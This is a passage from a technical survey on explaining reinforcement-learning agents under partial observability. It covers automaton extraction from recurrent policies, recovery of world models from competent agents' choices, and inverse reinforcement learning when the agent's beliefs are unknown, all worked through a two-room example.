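This automaton is deterministic, and its only path is the one the agent takes. The entry for node 2 after "room" shows a limit of any summary made from recordings. Ordinary runs do not show whether the agent would stay in node 2 after a failed b, as it would if it stored a simple bit, or return to node 1, as it would if it tracked a belief. To find out, the explainer has to make b fail.

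#### Extraction

In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) turn a trained recurrent network into an automaton in four steps.

1. They train two small networks to compress the agent's memory vector and its processed observation into short codes, in which every entry is −1, 0 or 1, and to rebuild the originals from the codes.
2. They insert these networks into the agent, so that everything it remembers and observes passes through the codes. If its play gets worse, they train it further to match the original's action probabilities.
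3. They run the agent and record which memory code follows which, after which observation code, and with which action.
4. They merge codes that lead to equivalent behaviour, which gives the smallest equivalent automaton.

The first tests of this method used artificial tasks with known answers. In one task, the current observation was enough; in another, observations were useless, so the agent had to count steps; a third required both observing and counting. Each task had four settings, and the method recovered the correct minimal automaton in 11 of the 12 cases.

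They then applied it to agents for six Atari games. In Pong, Freeway, Bowling and Boxing, the automaton scored the same or almost the same as the original agent. In Breakout, the score fell from 773 to around 400, and in Space Invaders from 1,820 to between 1,040 and 1,430. The codes did not capture rare but important moments. For example, the Breakout agent has to press the fire button after clearing the first board, and the automaton did not.

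#### Which Atari agents used memory

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) argue in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that the smallest automaton is hard to interpret because it merges situations that mean different things. In the random-start version, for example, the best agent presses b when it is unsure of its room and again when it is certain that it is in room 2. The second b never fails, so no recorded run distinguishes the two situations, and the smallest automaton has one b node and one a node. The agent is unsure in two thirds of its visits to the b node and certain in the other third, so it would be wrong to label the node either "unsure" or "thinks it is in room 2".

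Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the unmerged automaton and simplify only its drawing. For instance, they replace a long chain of steps with a single arrow. This leaves the decision points, where the next step depends on the observation. They then remove branches one at a time, keeping each removal unless the score falls by more than a set tolerance.

In all seven deterministic Atari games tested, where the same actions always produce the same result, every decision point could be removed without lowering the score. This left a fixed sequence of actions that ignores the screen.

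| Game | What the smallest automaton of Koul and colleagues used | Decision points found by Danesh and colleagues | Decision points after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The current screen only | 0 or 2 | 0 |
| Bowling | Memory only | 5 | 0 |
| Freeway | Neither (it always moves up) | not tested | not tested |
| Breakout | Screen and memory | 4 or 5 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | Screen and memory | 35 or 102 | 0 |
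| Boxing | Screen and memory | 0 | 0 |

(The two figures in a cell come from different code lengths.)

One automaton for Pong needs only the screen, and another needs only memory. Both can be correct, because in a deterministic game either the screen or the number of steps so far is enough to identify the agent's position in a fixed run. The smallest automaton therefore cannot show whether an agent uses its memory. Swapping the memory state or adding randomness to the game would be a more direct test.

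Pruning also changes the policy, so the result shows the behaviour needed to achieve the score, not what the original agent does. Before pruning, the Pong agent chose between loops at the start of each round. The choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, and did not affect the result. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by whether the temperature is odd or even. A saliency map would highlight the ball, and a viewer might conclude that the agent was planning its shot.

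Every branch could be removed only in environments without randomness. In three control tasks with some randomness, two decision points remained for balancing a pole on a cart and for swinging up a jointed arm, and both automata were easy to follow. In the pole task, for example, the agent pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold and then pushes right. In the third task, a simulated moon landing, 184 or 230 decision points remained, and Danesh and colleagues could not describe the strategy concisely. In randomised versions of Atari games, different runs passed through mostly different nodes. Danesh and colleagues suggest that either the method is inadequate or such agents store many separate action sequences.

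### Graphs over a memory the agent learned

Nishimori, Koyamada and Ishii (2023), in *End-to-End Policy Gradient Method for POMDPs and Explainable Agents*, give the agent a small memory from the start instead of extracting one from a larger memory. The agent is always in one of a fixed number of internal states. At each step, it updates this state from the previous observation and internal state, then chooses its action from the current observation and internal state. After training, they run the agent 10,000 times, with the agent always taking its most probable action, and draw a graph in which each node is a pair of observation and internal state.

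For the agent with one bit of memory, this graph has a node ("room", bit 0), where the agent takes action a, and a node ("room", bit 1), where it takes action b. It is the two-node automaton with the observation written on each node.

They tested two small problems. In Heaven/Hell, the agent sees only at the start which end of a branching path holds the reward. Two internal states were enough, and the graph shows that the agent uses them to remember the reward's location until it reaches the branch. The graph also shows that the agent wasted a step at the start whenever the reward was on the right.

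In the Tiger problem, the agent can listen for a tiger behind one of two doors, and it hears the tiger behind the wrong door 15% of the time. The reward is 0.1 for opening the safe door, −1 for opening the tiger's door and −0.01 for listening. The graph shows that the agent opens a door only after hearing the tiger behind the other one at least twice in a row. This is sensible because, after one sound, opening the other door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15 × 1 = −0.065. After two matching sounds, the probability that the tiger is behind the door where it was heard rises to about 0.97, and the expected reward of opening the other door is about +0.067.

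Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed list of internal states limits the method to relatively simple tasks. The method also cannot explain an existing agent, because the memory has to be part of the agent's design.

### Choosing a summary

| Summary | Fidelity | Size | Readability | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree or rule over belief features | Exact at the beliefs it covers, if the agent acts on the correct belief | Grows with the number of beliefs | Conditions in plain terms, though sometimes indirect | A POMDP model, also when using the summary |
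| Automaton extracted from a recurrent agent | Equal or nearly equal scores in four of six Atari games, much lower in two | 1 to 33 nodes after merging, up to about 2,600 before | Nodes without names, and merging can mix meanings | Access to the network, and further training |
| Graph over learned internal states | Shows the agent's own memory, with its most probable actions | A few internal states per observation | Each node shows an observation, but the reader must interpret the internal state | An agent designed this way, and a simple task |

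Belief features suit an agent that plans with an explicit POMDP, such as the autonomous vehicle with the question marks on its display. They explain an action by what the agent had reason to think, which an unlabelled node cannot do. An automaton is better for a trained recurrent network that has no model of its environment, particularly for checking whether the agent reacts to its observations at all. The explainer should keep both the automaton from before merging and the smallest one, and compare their scores before interpreting either. If the agent has not been built yet and the task is small, giving it a discrete memory avoids extraction errors.

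An explainer who has only recordings cannot use any of these methods and has to guess which part of the history matters. For the agent with one bit of memory, the right guess is "has it pressed `a` an odd number of times?" This keeps the graph at two nodes and remains correct after the forced second press, where the tree failed. But if the recordings contain only ordinary runs, "is this the first step?" fits them equally well.

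## Recovering a world model from an agent's behaviour

An explainer who can give an agent new goals and watch how it responds has more evidence than one who has only recordings of its behaviour. If the agent reliably picks the plan that is more likely to succeed, its choices contain information about how the environment works.

Three recent papers turn this idea into theorems about world models, which predict how the environment responds to actions. Zhu notes that the term is still loosely defined and covers anything from learned simulators to models that generate observations and actions together. Richens and colleagues use it narrowly, for an approximation of the transition function T(s, a, s′) with limited error. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and goal inference, the subject of the next section, derives a goal from a policy and a model. Here the explainer tries to derive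 the model from the goal and the policy.

### Questions in the form of goals

Richens and colleagues study environments with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which the agent sees the state and can get from any state to any other. The agent chooses its actions without randomness, based on its goal and its history.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal combines several of these in a fixed order, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also allow the agent to complete any one of several sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

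The theorem assumes that, for every such goal up to some depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is called the failure rate. With δ = 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time on a goal where the best agent would succeed 80% of the time. This limits the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible performance.

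The two-room example needs two changes to fit this setting. Suppose the rooms are red and blue, so the agent can see where it is. Suppose also that pressing a at the goal starts a new run, which begins in room 2 with a probability p that the explainer does not know, while pressing b at the goal does nothing. To find p, the explainer picks a number k and gives the agent this goal:

- press a now, and then have at most k of the next 50 restarts lead to room 2; or
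- press b now, and then have more than k of the next 50 restarts lead to room 2.

The first press commits the agent to one of the two options. After that, it can only trigger the 50 restarts and has no influence over where each one leads. The number of restarts in room 2 has the same distribution as the number of heads in 50 tosses of a biased coin. A good agent therefore presses b when k is small and a when k is large, and it switches near the median of that distribution, which is close to 50p.

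Let p be 0.5. At k = 24, the chance of at most k restarts in room 2 is 0.444 and the chance of more is 0.556. At k = 25 the two figures swap. The best agent therefore switches at 25, and 25/50 gives the correct probability. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because the worse option has a 0.444 chance of success, below the required 0.9 × 0.556 ≈ 0.501.

Richens and colleagues prove that this procedure works for every transition, with an error of at most

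√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Fifty attempts correspond to a depth of 101, since each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening press takes one. For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.075. This is cautious, since an explainer who sees the switch at 25 and trusts the failure rate can calculate that p lies between about 0.485 and 0.515.

The explainer needs only the agent's first press for each k, so the agent never has to carry out the goal. The procedure needs no access to the agent's network, but it needs an agent that accepts arbitrary goals. This rules out the agents in most of the earlier examples, because they were trained for one task.

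The bound shrinks as the depth grows, for any failure rate below 1. The policy of an agent that often fails at very long goals, but not much more often than it must, therefore still contains an accurate model. Rare events are an exception. For p = 0.01, with the same depth and failure rate, the permitted error is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability, so the agent may choose as if the event never happened. Good general performance therefore does not show that an agent takes rare accidents into account.

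#### Goals one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that nothing could be recovered from an agent that is only good at immediate goals. Suppose the explainer asks an agent in room 1 to be in room 2 after the next step, and the agent presses a. This shows that a is at least as likely to work as b, but a might work every time or one time in a hundred. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices cannot narrow them down.

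#### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most 5 possible results. The simplified questions compare a series of successes with a series of failures. For example, the agent might choose between one restart in room 2 and seven restarts in a row in room 1. If p is 0.2, these have probabilities 0.2 and 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21, so it chooses the seven restarts. It would prefer the single restart to eight in a row, which have a probability of about 0.17. These two choices imply that p is between about 0.188 and 0.203.

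The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.031 with depths of 200 or more. For those trained on 500 steps, it stayed between about 0.155 and 0.171 at every depth. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption that an agent's failure rate is limited on every goal. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average.

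But these agents were model-based, meaning that each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The procedure had no access to those estimates, so recovering them from the agent's choices alone is a real test of it. The result is weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that agents trained without an explicit model must also learn one. That claim rests on the proof. The errors probably levelled off because the recovered model can hardly be more accurate than the one the agent used.

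### Where the proof uses full observability

Richens and colleagues state that their proof covers only fully observed environments. They add that it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible.

The assumption is needed to show that the best possible chance of success depends only on p. The proof first gives the agent an imaginary action that takes it straight back to the state under test. With this action, the chance of any particular sequence of N restarts, r of them in room 2, is pʳ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʳ, and no agent can do better. The proof must then show that an agent without the imaginary action can do equally well.

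The paper's first lemma constructs a policy that reaches any chosen state with certainty. At each step, the policy looks up the current state and takes the action most likely to move it one step closer along a planned route. If the action leads somewhere else, the policy continues from there. The sixth lemma uses this policy to return to the state under test after every attempt, and to recognise that state on arrival.

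An agent that observes "room" in both rooms cannot follow such a policy. If it is memoryless and always presses b, it returns to the goal from room 2 but gets stuck after a restart in room 1. It can complete 50 restarts only if each of the first 49 leads to room 2, so its choice between "at most k" and "more than k" would no longer depend on the median. Unless some other policy can return to the goal with certainty, the agent's choices depend on both the probability p and the difficulty of returning to the goal.

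### Acting at random when the state is hidden

Cifuentes (2026) proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that choosing actions at random is such a policy. In a finite environment where every state can be reached from every other, a random agent eventually returns to the state under test and takes the right action there with probability 1. Because the agent ignores its observations, their probabilities cancel out of the calculation, and the probability of each sequence is again pʳ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʳ.

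In the two rooms, a coin-flipping agent always reaches the goal eventually, taking six presses on average from room 1 and four from room 2. Each restart then leads to room 2 with probability p, whether or not the agent can tell which room it is in. The agent needs no navigation skill and only has to get its first press right.

Since the proof uses a random policy, Cifuentes first extends the original theorem to agents that choose at random. This costs accuracy and requires a failure rate below one half. For N attempts, the error is at most

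√(2p(1 − p)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

The next table compares the two bounds for p = 0.5 and 50 attempts.

| Failure rate δ | Agent that sees the state and does not randomise | Agent that may randomise, with the state visible or hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.121 |
| 0.4 | 0.091 | 0.178 |
| 0.49 | 0.099 | 0.271 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | no bound |

The last row follows from considering an agent that flips a coin to choose between the two options and then carries out its choice perfectly. It succeeds half the time, whatever p is. No agent's success rate can exceed 1, so this agent's failure rate is never above one half, and its choices contain no information about p.

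Cifuentes also shows that questions with only two sequences, like the single restart against seven, are enough for agents that do not randomise. The error from these questions shrinks roughly in proportion to (log N)/N, faster than in the original theorem.

#### What the result depends on

Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive because it holds even if every state looks the same. He explains that the goals refer to the true states, although the agent receives only observations. An agent can therefore achieve a goal without knowing it. In the two-room example, it may complete 50 restarts, 20 of them in room 2, and so satisfy "at most 25" without being able to count how many were in room 2.

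This makes the assumption of competence much stronger than it looks. Suppose the building has two floors that look and work the same, and a restart leads to the upper floor with probability 0.8. The agent could press buttons forever without learning this probability. If it nevertheless answers questions about the upper floor correctly, it must have learned from something other than its own observations, such as a training reward computed from the simulator's full state. The theorem would then let the explainer recover the 0.8. But if an agent learned only from its observations, we have no reason to expect the competence that the theorem assumes.

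Stating goals in terms of observations removes this oddity but also loses part of the result. If all states look alike, every policy satisfies such goals equally well, so an optimal agent's choices reveal nothing about the transitions. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions can be recovered in less extreme cases. In the two rooms, p should be recoverable, because the goal looks different from the rooms. The first press of b after a restart reaches the goal exactly when the run began in room 2, so the explainer can ask how often that press reaches the goal.

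Acting at random is also optimal only because the goals have no time limit. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if the agent were also judged on speed. The two-room example shows how a time penalty can distort the answers even when the agent sees its room. Suppose success loses a tenth of its value with every step. The agent needs one press to return to the goal from room 2 and two from room 1. Restarts in room 2 therefore save time, which makes the option that requires many of them more attractive. With p = 0.5, the agent would choose as if p were about 0.53.

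### Bets on future observations

Different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour, so an agent's success need not reveal the true transition probabilities. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) therefore replaces questions about states with tests. A test T consists of a sequence of actions and a set of observation sequences that count as success. Its probability p_T(h) is the chance of success if the agent takes those actions after history h. The predictive state is the list of these probabilities for many tests.

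Two tests are enough to give the predictive state in the two rooms with the original rules and no paint. The probability that pressing b reaches the goal equals the belief that the agent is in room 2, and the probability that pressing a and then b reaches it equals the belief that the agent is in room 1. The predictive state here contains the same information as the belief, but describing it does not require mentioning hidden rooms, so an explainer who does not know what the hidden states are could still ask about it.

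Each test becomes a bet. The agent reports L if it expects success and R if it does not, the actions follow, and it wins if it was right. The report has no effect on the environment. If the agent places the worse bet with probability w, its regret on the test, as a share of the best possible chance of winning, is

w × 4m / (1 + 2m), where m = |p_T(h) − ½|.

The margin m measures how far the test's success probability is from 1/2. An agent that always bets the wrong way has a regret of 0.89 when the test succeeds with probability 0.9, but only 0.18 when it succeeds with probability 0.55.

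Unlike the other two papers, Nayebi limits only the agent's average regret, over many histories and tests. This is closer to what people can measure, and it allows for the kind of agent in Richens and colleagues' experiment, which failed badly at some goals. If the average regret is at most D, then on tests with a margin of at least g, the average probability of the wrong bet is at most

D / (q × c), where c = 4g / (1 + 2g)

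and q is the share of cases with such a margin. Suppose the average regret is 0.05 and half of the cases involve tests that succeed less than 25% or more than 75% of the time. Then c is 2/3, and the agent bets the wrong way in at most 15% of those cases.

#### The cost of merging two histories

The theorem most relevant to hidden states concerns pairs of histories that end in the same observation. Here, the agent's memory means any summary of its history that determines all its bets. If the memory is the same after two histories, the agent must bet the same way after both, so if a test very probably succeeds after one and very probably fails after the other, any bet on it is wrong for one of them.

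By Nayebi's bound, the agent's average regret over such pairs is at least q′ × c/2. Here q′ is the probability that, for a randomly drawn pair and test, the memory merges the pair and the test succeeds with probability at least ½ + g after one history and at most ½ − g after the other.

In the random-start version, pressing b never reaches the goal right after a failed b, but always reaches it after a failed b followed by a. Both histories end with the observation "room", so a memoryless agent must place the same bet on b after each. If the evaluation uses only these two histories and this test, q′ is 1 and c is close to 1, so the regret is at least about one half.

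The result depends on the tests. If half of them check whether pressing a reaches the goal, which it never does from either room, q′ is one half and the bound drops to about one quarter. If all of them check this, the agent can merge the two histories without doing worse. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test.

The bets can even fail to reveal a distinction that the task requires. In the random-start version, the agent starts with a belief of 0.5, and after one failed b it is certain to be in room 1. At the start, every test has a probability of 0, 0.5 or 1. Where the probability is 0.5, both bets are equally good, and where it is 0 or 1, the failed b doesn't change it. An agent could therefore place identical bets in both situations with no regret. But to do well at reaching the goal, it must press b at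 the start and a after the failed b.

#### From bets to probabilities

This happens because a win-or-lose bet shows only whether the agent thinks the probability of success is above or below one half. Nayebi proves that even the best choices on all such bets do not determine the predictive state. In the two-room example, the best bet on every test is the same whether a run begins in room 2 with probability 0.6 or 0.9.

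The solution is to vary the odds. The explainer offers a choice between the test and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeats the offer with K different lotteries. If the chances are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, an agent that thinks the test succeeds with probability 0.6 prefers it to the six worst lotteries, and one that thinks 0.9 prefers it to the nine worst. The share of offers in which the agent chooses the test is the estimate. If the average regret over all these offers is at most D, the average squared error of the estimates is at most

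2D + 1/(4K²).

With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. It can reach 0.11 with an average regret of 0.005 and 0.32 with an average regret of 0.05, so the guarantee is useful only if the agent has very low regret.

The explainer has to make these estimates separately for each test and history. Nayebi also shows when an explainer can recover the rules by which the predictions change after each action and observation. This requires that the predictions for a finite set of core tests determine those for all other tests through weighted sums, and that the explainer can put the agent in enough sufficiently different histories. He suggests that restricted workflows that can be reset might meet these conditions.

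### Recovery and necessity

A recovery theorem gives a procedure for computing numbers from an agent's answers, such as the 0.5 for a restart in room 2. A necessity theorem shows only that every agent with low enough regret must have a certain property, such as a memory that distinguishes two histories. The result about win-or-lose bets shows that necessity does not imply recovery, because low regret guarantees mostly correct bets, but the underlying probabilities cannot be recovered from those bets.

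An agent can satisfy the theorem about memory without computing anything like a belief in advance, although Nayebi does write of "belief-like memory". For example, an agent that stores its whole history word for word satisfies the theorem because it never merges two histories. Still, if an agent does well on tests that require it to distinguish between histories, the theorem gives a reason to keep looking when a probe doesn't find that distinction.

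Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A giant table listing the right action for every history and goal would contain the same information, and the same questions would extract it. Changing the agent's activations is one way to test whether it uses the model.

A recovered model also does not always determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a lamp lights up after half of all presses, whichever button the agent presses. In one possible design, a hidden coin flip alone controls the lamp. In another, heads lights it after button a and tails lights it after button b. If the agent pressed a and the lamp lit up, pressing b would also have lit it in the first design but not in the second. Both designs give the same transition probabilities.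 Nayebi uses an example of this kind to prove that transition probabilities do not generally settle what would have happened in such cases.

Nayebi mentions two other extensions of the original theorem from 2026, one by Khetarpal and colleagues and one by Harwood, Faustino and Altair, and says both concern recovery in fully observed settings.

### What an explainer can infer from competence

These theorems require much stronger evidence of competence than the usual good average score on one task. In the random-start version, the plan that earns the maximum score is best whenever the probability of starting in room 2 is above about 0.25. A maximum score therefore cannot show whether the agent takes that probability to be 0.3 or 0.9. It also does not show that the agent "knows which room it is in", because an agent with only a step counter could earn the same score.

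Competence across many goals supports stronger conclusions, but the explainer first needs evidence of that competence. Measuring an agent's regret means comparing its performance with the best possible performance, which usually can't be calculated without a model of the environment. If the explainer already has an accurate model, recovering another from a nearly perfect agent adds little. Recovering a model is more useful when the explainer has no model but has independent reasons to trust the agent, or when the agent may be wrong.

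Richens and colleagues offer a variation on their theorem for the second situation. If the agent is competent by the standards of its own world model, whether or not that model is correct, the same questions recover the model. This assumes that the agent has a model and mostly acts in line with it. Poor results alone would not show that the agent lacks a model, since it might have one and plan badly.

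Bets against lotteries could be used in the same way. The agent that wrongly assumes the fixed start, whose mistake a belief probe concealed, would always choose a lottery over a bet that pressing b reaches the goal, even if the lottery had only a 5% chance of winning. These choices give an estimate of 0 for the probability that b reaches the goal, which is the agent's own mistaken view. The agent's average regret on these offers is 0.25, so Nayebi's guarantee does not make the estimate accurate about the environment. An explanation of the agent's first press needs the gap between this estimate and the true probability of 0.5.

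Recovering a world model from an agent's bets works only if its bets and actions come from the same beliefs. Language-model agents are the easiest to question because they can take bets in plain text, but *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* found that they sometimes act against beliefs they have just written down. The explainer should therefore check whether the bets predict what the agent does next.

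## Inferring an agent's goals when its beliefs are unknown

The procedures for recovering a world model need an agent that pursues goals chosen by the explainer. Often the explainer instead knows roughly how the environment works and wants to find out the agent's goal. The usual approach treats the agent's choices as evidence of its goal, but choices also depend on beliefs, so an explainer who is wrong about the agent's beliefs can easily infer the wrong goal.

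### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would make an agent's recorded behaviour sensible. Russell's original 1998 statement of the problem, quoted in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011), lists three inputs: measurements of the agent's behaviour, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. Most later algorithms assume that the agent observes the state directly.

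In the standard form, due to Ng and Russell, the observer knows the states, the transitions and the agent's policy π, and looks for a reward function R such that

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a.

As before, Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, but here the agent follows π afterwards. The condition means that the agent never gains by departing from π for one step. Infinitely many reward functions satisfy it, including one that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell therefore prefer the function under which π beats the alternatives by the widest total margin, with a penalty that favours functions that are nonzero in only a few states.

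Other methods allow for mistakes by assuming that the agent is noisily rational, meaning it picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). The higher β is, the more reliably the agent picks the best action.

Both approaches evaluate an action in the true state. Choi and Kim call this the assumption of an omniscient agent and point out that even experts often have limited senses. Ten years later, *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) still described most work in the field as using MDPs.

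### A sensible press that looks like a mistake

In the random-start version of the two-room example, suppose the agent begins in room 1. It presses b and stays where it is, then presses a, then presses b again and reaches the goal. This is the best plan for an agent that starts with a belief of 0.5. An observer watches through a camera that shows the room number and assumes the agent can see the number too.

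Suppose the observer uses standard IRL, and the only unknown is the reward w for reaching the goal. The agent pressed both a and b in room 1, so both must be optimal there. But pressing a is worth 0.9w and pressing b is worth 0.81w, and these are equal only if w = 0. The observer concludes that the agent does not care about the goal.

If the observer allows rewards for individual presses, a reward of 0.09 for pressing b in room 1 also fits the agent's behavior. This reward makes both buttons worth 0.9 there, so the agent seems to slightly like a useless button. This matters if someone uses the inferred reward to predict or train another agent, because an agent that had this reward and could see the rooms would lose nothing by pressing b in room 1 forever.

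A noisily rational model fails more gradually. Suppose the observer gives equal probability to the hypotheses that the agent wants the goal (a reward of 1) and that it is indifferent and presses each button half the time. With β = 20, the next table compares this observer with one who knows that the agent's starting belief is 0.5.

| What the observer assumes | Probability of the first b if the agent wants the goal | Probability that it wants the goal, after the first b | The same, after b, a, b |
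|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the room | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| The agent's belief is 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The first press is evidence against the agent wanting the goal in one row and evidence for it in the other. More runs that begin in room 1 make the first observer more confident in the wrong answer. After 100 such runs, the observer's estimated probability that the agent wants the goal is below 1%. Runs that begin in room 2, where b works at once, push the estimate the other way. If the observer already knows that the agent wants the goal and estimates β instead, the agent will look careless.

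### One press, many explanations

Even an observer who knows that beliefs matter cannot read both the belief and the goal from one action. Let p be the agent's belief that it is in room 2, and suppose that each failed press of b costs it a penalty c, which the observer does not know. For moderate penalties, b is the better first press if

p > (0.09 + c) / (0.361 + 1.9c).

An agent presses b when the probability it assigns to room 2 is above a threshold, which is 0.25 without a penalty for failing and about 0.42 with a penalty of c = 0.3. An agent that considers room 2 30% likely and has no penalty will press b, and so will an agent that considers it 45% likely and has a penalty of 0.3. Seeing the agent press b rules out some combinations, such as a belief of 0.3 with a penalty of 0.3, but many other combinations of beliefs and goals would lead to the same action.

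Longer records can be ambiguous too. An agent that presses b forever in room 1 might want to reach the goal but be unable to learn from its failures, or it might want to stay in room 1.

The explainer can learn more about an agent's goal by changing the agent's information but not the goal itself, for example by revealing a hidden feature. If the rooms are painted different colours and the agent presses a in room 1 and b in room 2, it evidently wants the goal, and its failed press in the unpainted building probably came from not knowing which room it was in. This only works if the agent has learned what the colours mean.

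### When the observer knows the starting belief

Choi and Kim extend IRL to POMDPs. Their observer knows the states, transitions, observation probabilities, discount factor and initial belief, and looks for a reward function that makes the agent's behaviour optimal given its beliefs. The observer is given either an explicit policy, written as an automaton of the kind discussed earlier, or recorded actions and observations. With recordings, the observer works out the agent's belief at every step using the belief update.

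The main difficulty is computational. An MDP with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, but a POMDP has infinitely many, and each would have to be compared with the agent's policy at infinitely many beliefs. When the agent's policy is represented as an automaton, Choi and Kim consider only the beliefs that the agent reaches and compare the policy with slightly altered versions of itself. One approach changes a node's action and all of its outgoing edges. Another, based on the witness theorem from POMDP planning, mostly redirects one edge at a time. In Heaven/Hell, a problem with a reward at one end of a branching path, the first approach would require about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ alternatives, while the second needed 3,260 and took about six seconds.

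The automaton-based methods were tested on five small problems with between 2 and 129 states. In four of them, a policy that was optimal for the recovered reward did as well as the expert by the true reward. In the fifth, a version of RockSample, it fell short of the expert by 13.42. By the recovered reward, the two policies were equally good in all five problems, so an explainer who did not know the true reward would have had no sign of the shortfall.

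They also show why comparing reward functions number by number is a poor idea. In their version of the Tiger problem, the agent receives −1 for listening, 10 for opening the safe door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. Lowering the 10 to 5.68 leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Raising the reward for listening to 3.05 is a slightly smaller change by the usual measure of distance, but it reduces the expected return of the resulting policy from 1.93 to 1.02.

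In the two-room example, an observer who sets the initial belief to 0.5 correctly finds that the presses b, a, b are optimal for any positive w. The agent that wrongly assumes the fixed start presses a first. If the observer gives this agent the correct belief of 0.5, the observer again finds that only w = 0 fits, because pressing a at that belief wastes a step. The observer therefore has to use the agent's own initial belief, since using the correct one instead may lead to the wrong w.

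### Inferring beliefs and desires together

If the agent's starting belief is unknown, the observer can infer it along with the agent's goals. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a model of how people do this.

In one scenario, a student leaves his office to find lunch. He can see a Korean food truck nearby, but a building hides a second parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner, sees a Lebanese truck and returns to the Korean one. Sixteen participants watched an animation of this. They judged that he most wanted Mexican food, although there was no Mexican truck in the scene, and that he had probably expected to find one behind the building. The model's inferences were similar.

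Its inference follows Bayes' rule. For a single action A,

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) · Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) · Pr(P | S) · Pr(B₀, D, S).

S is the situation, P is what the agent perceives in it, and D is the agent's desires. B is the pair of beliefs B₀ and B₁, which the agent holds before and after perceiving P. From right to left, the formula contains the observer's prior assumptions, what the agent would see, how it would update its belief, and what it would then do.

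To apply the same idea to the two rooms, suppose the observer thinks the agent's starting probability of being in room 2 is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and again that the agent either wants the goal or is indifferent to it. With β = 20, seeing the agent press b, a, b in a run from room 1 raises the probability that it wants the goal from 50% to 82%. The starting beliefs 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 now have probabilities of 16%, 40% and 44%. The observer has learned a lot about the goal but cannot tell whether the agent was unsure of its room or wrongly confident that it was in room 2.

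A model that includes more possible causes for an action will not always identify the actual cause, but it avoids the worse mistake of leaving that cause out. Baker and colleagues compared their model with a version called TrueBelief, built on Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the agent always knows the state of the world. They report that TrueBelief could not reproduce people's joint judgements about beliefs and desires, whereas the full model predicted them accurately across two experiments.

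The researchers tested the model against people's judgements about an animated triangle, which had no beliefs of its own, and fitted the model's value of β to those judgements. The results show that the model attributes beliefs as people do, which is what the researchers wanted to know, but not that its attributions would be correct for a trained agent. The model also assumes that the agent updates its beliefs rationally, plans efficiently, incurs a small penalty for each step and keeps the same desires throughout, and a neural network may satisfy none of these assumptions.

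### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that an observer cannot infer an agent's goals from its behaviour without making assumptions about the agent. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases. They mention false beliefs among an agent's possible failings, so an unknown belief can be treated as part of an unknown planner. They write for observers of people, in fully observable environments, but note that the setting also covers POMDPs with a discrete set of states if the state includes the whole history.

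For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy, namely the planner that outputs the policy whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. This ambiguity differs from the usual one in inverse reinforcement learning, which an observer can reduce by watching an optimal agent in many environments.

The natural reply is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward, and show that three useless explanations are among the simplest available. For the agent in the two rooms, they would be:

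- it presses these buttons whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero;
- it always takes the largest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for exactly the presses it makes;
- it always takes the smallest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for exactly those presses.

The proof is that each of these explanations needs little beyond a description of the policy, which every adequate explanation must contain in some form. The paper also shows that reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original. For example, the explanation that an agent wants to reach the goal and plans well is about as simple as the explanation that it wants to avoid the goal and plans as badly as possible.

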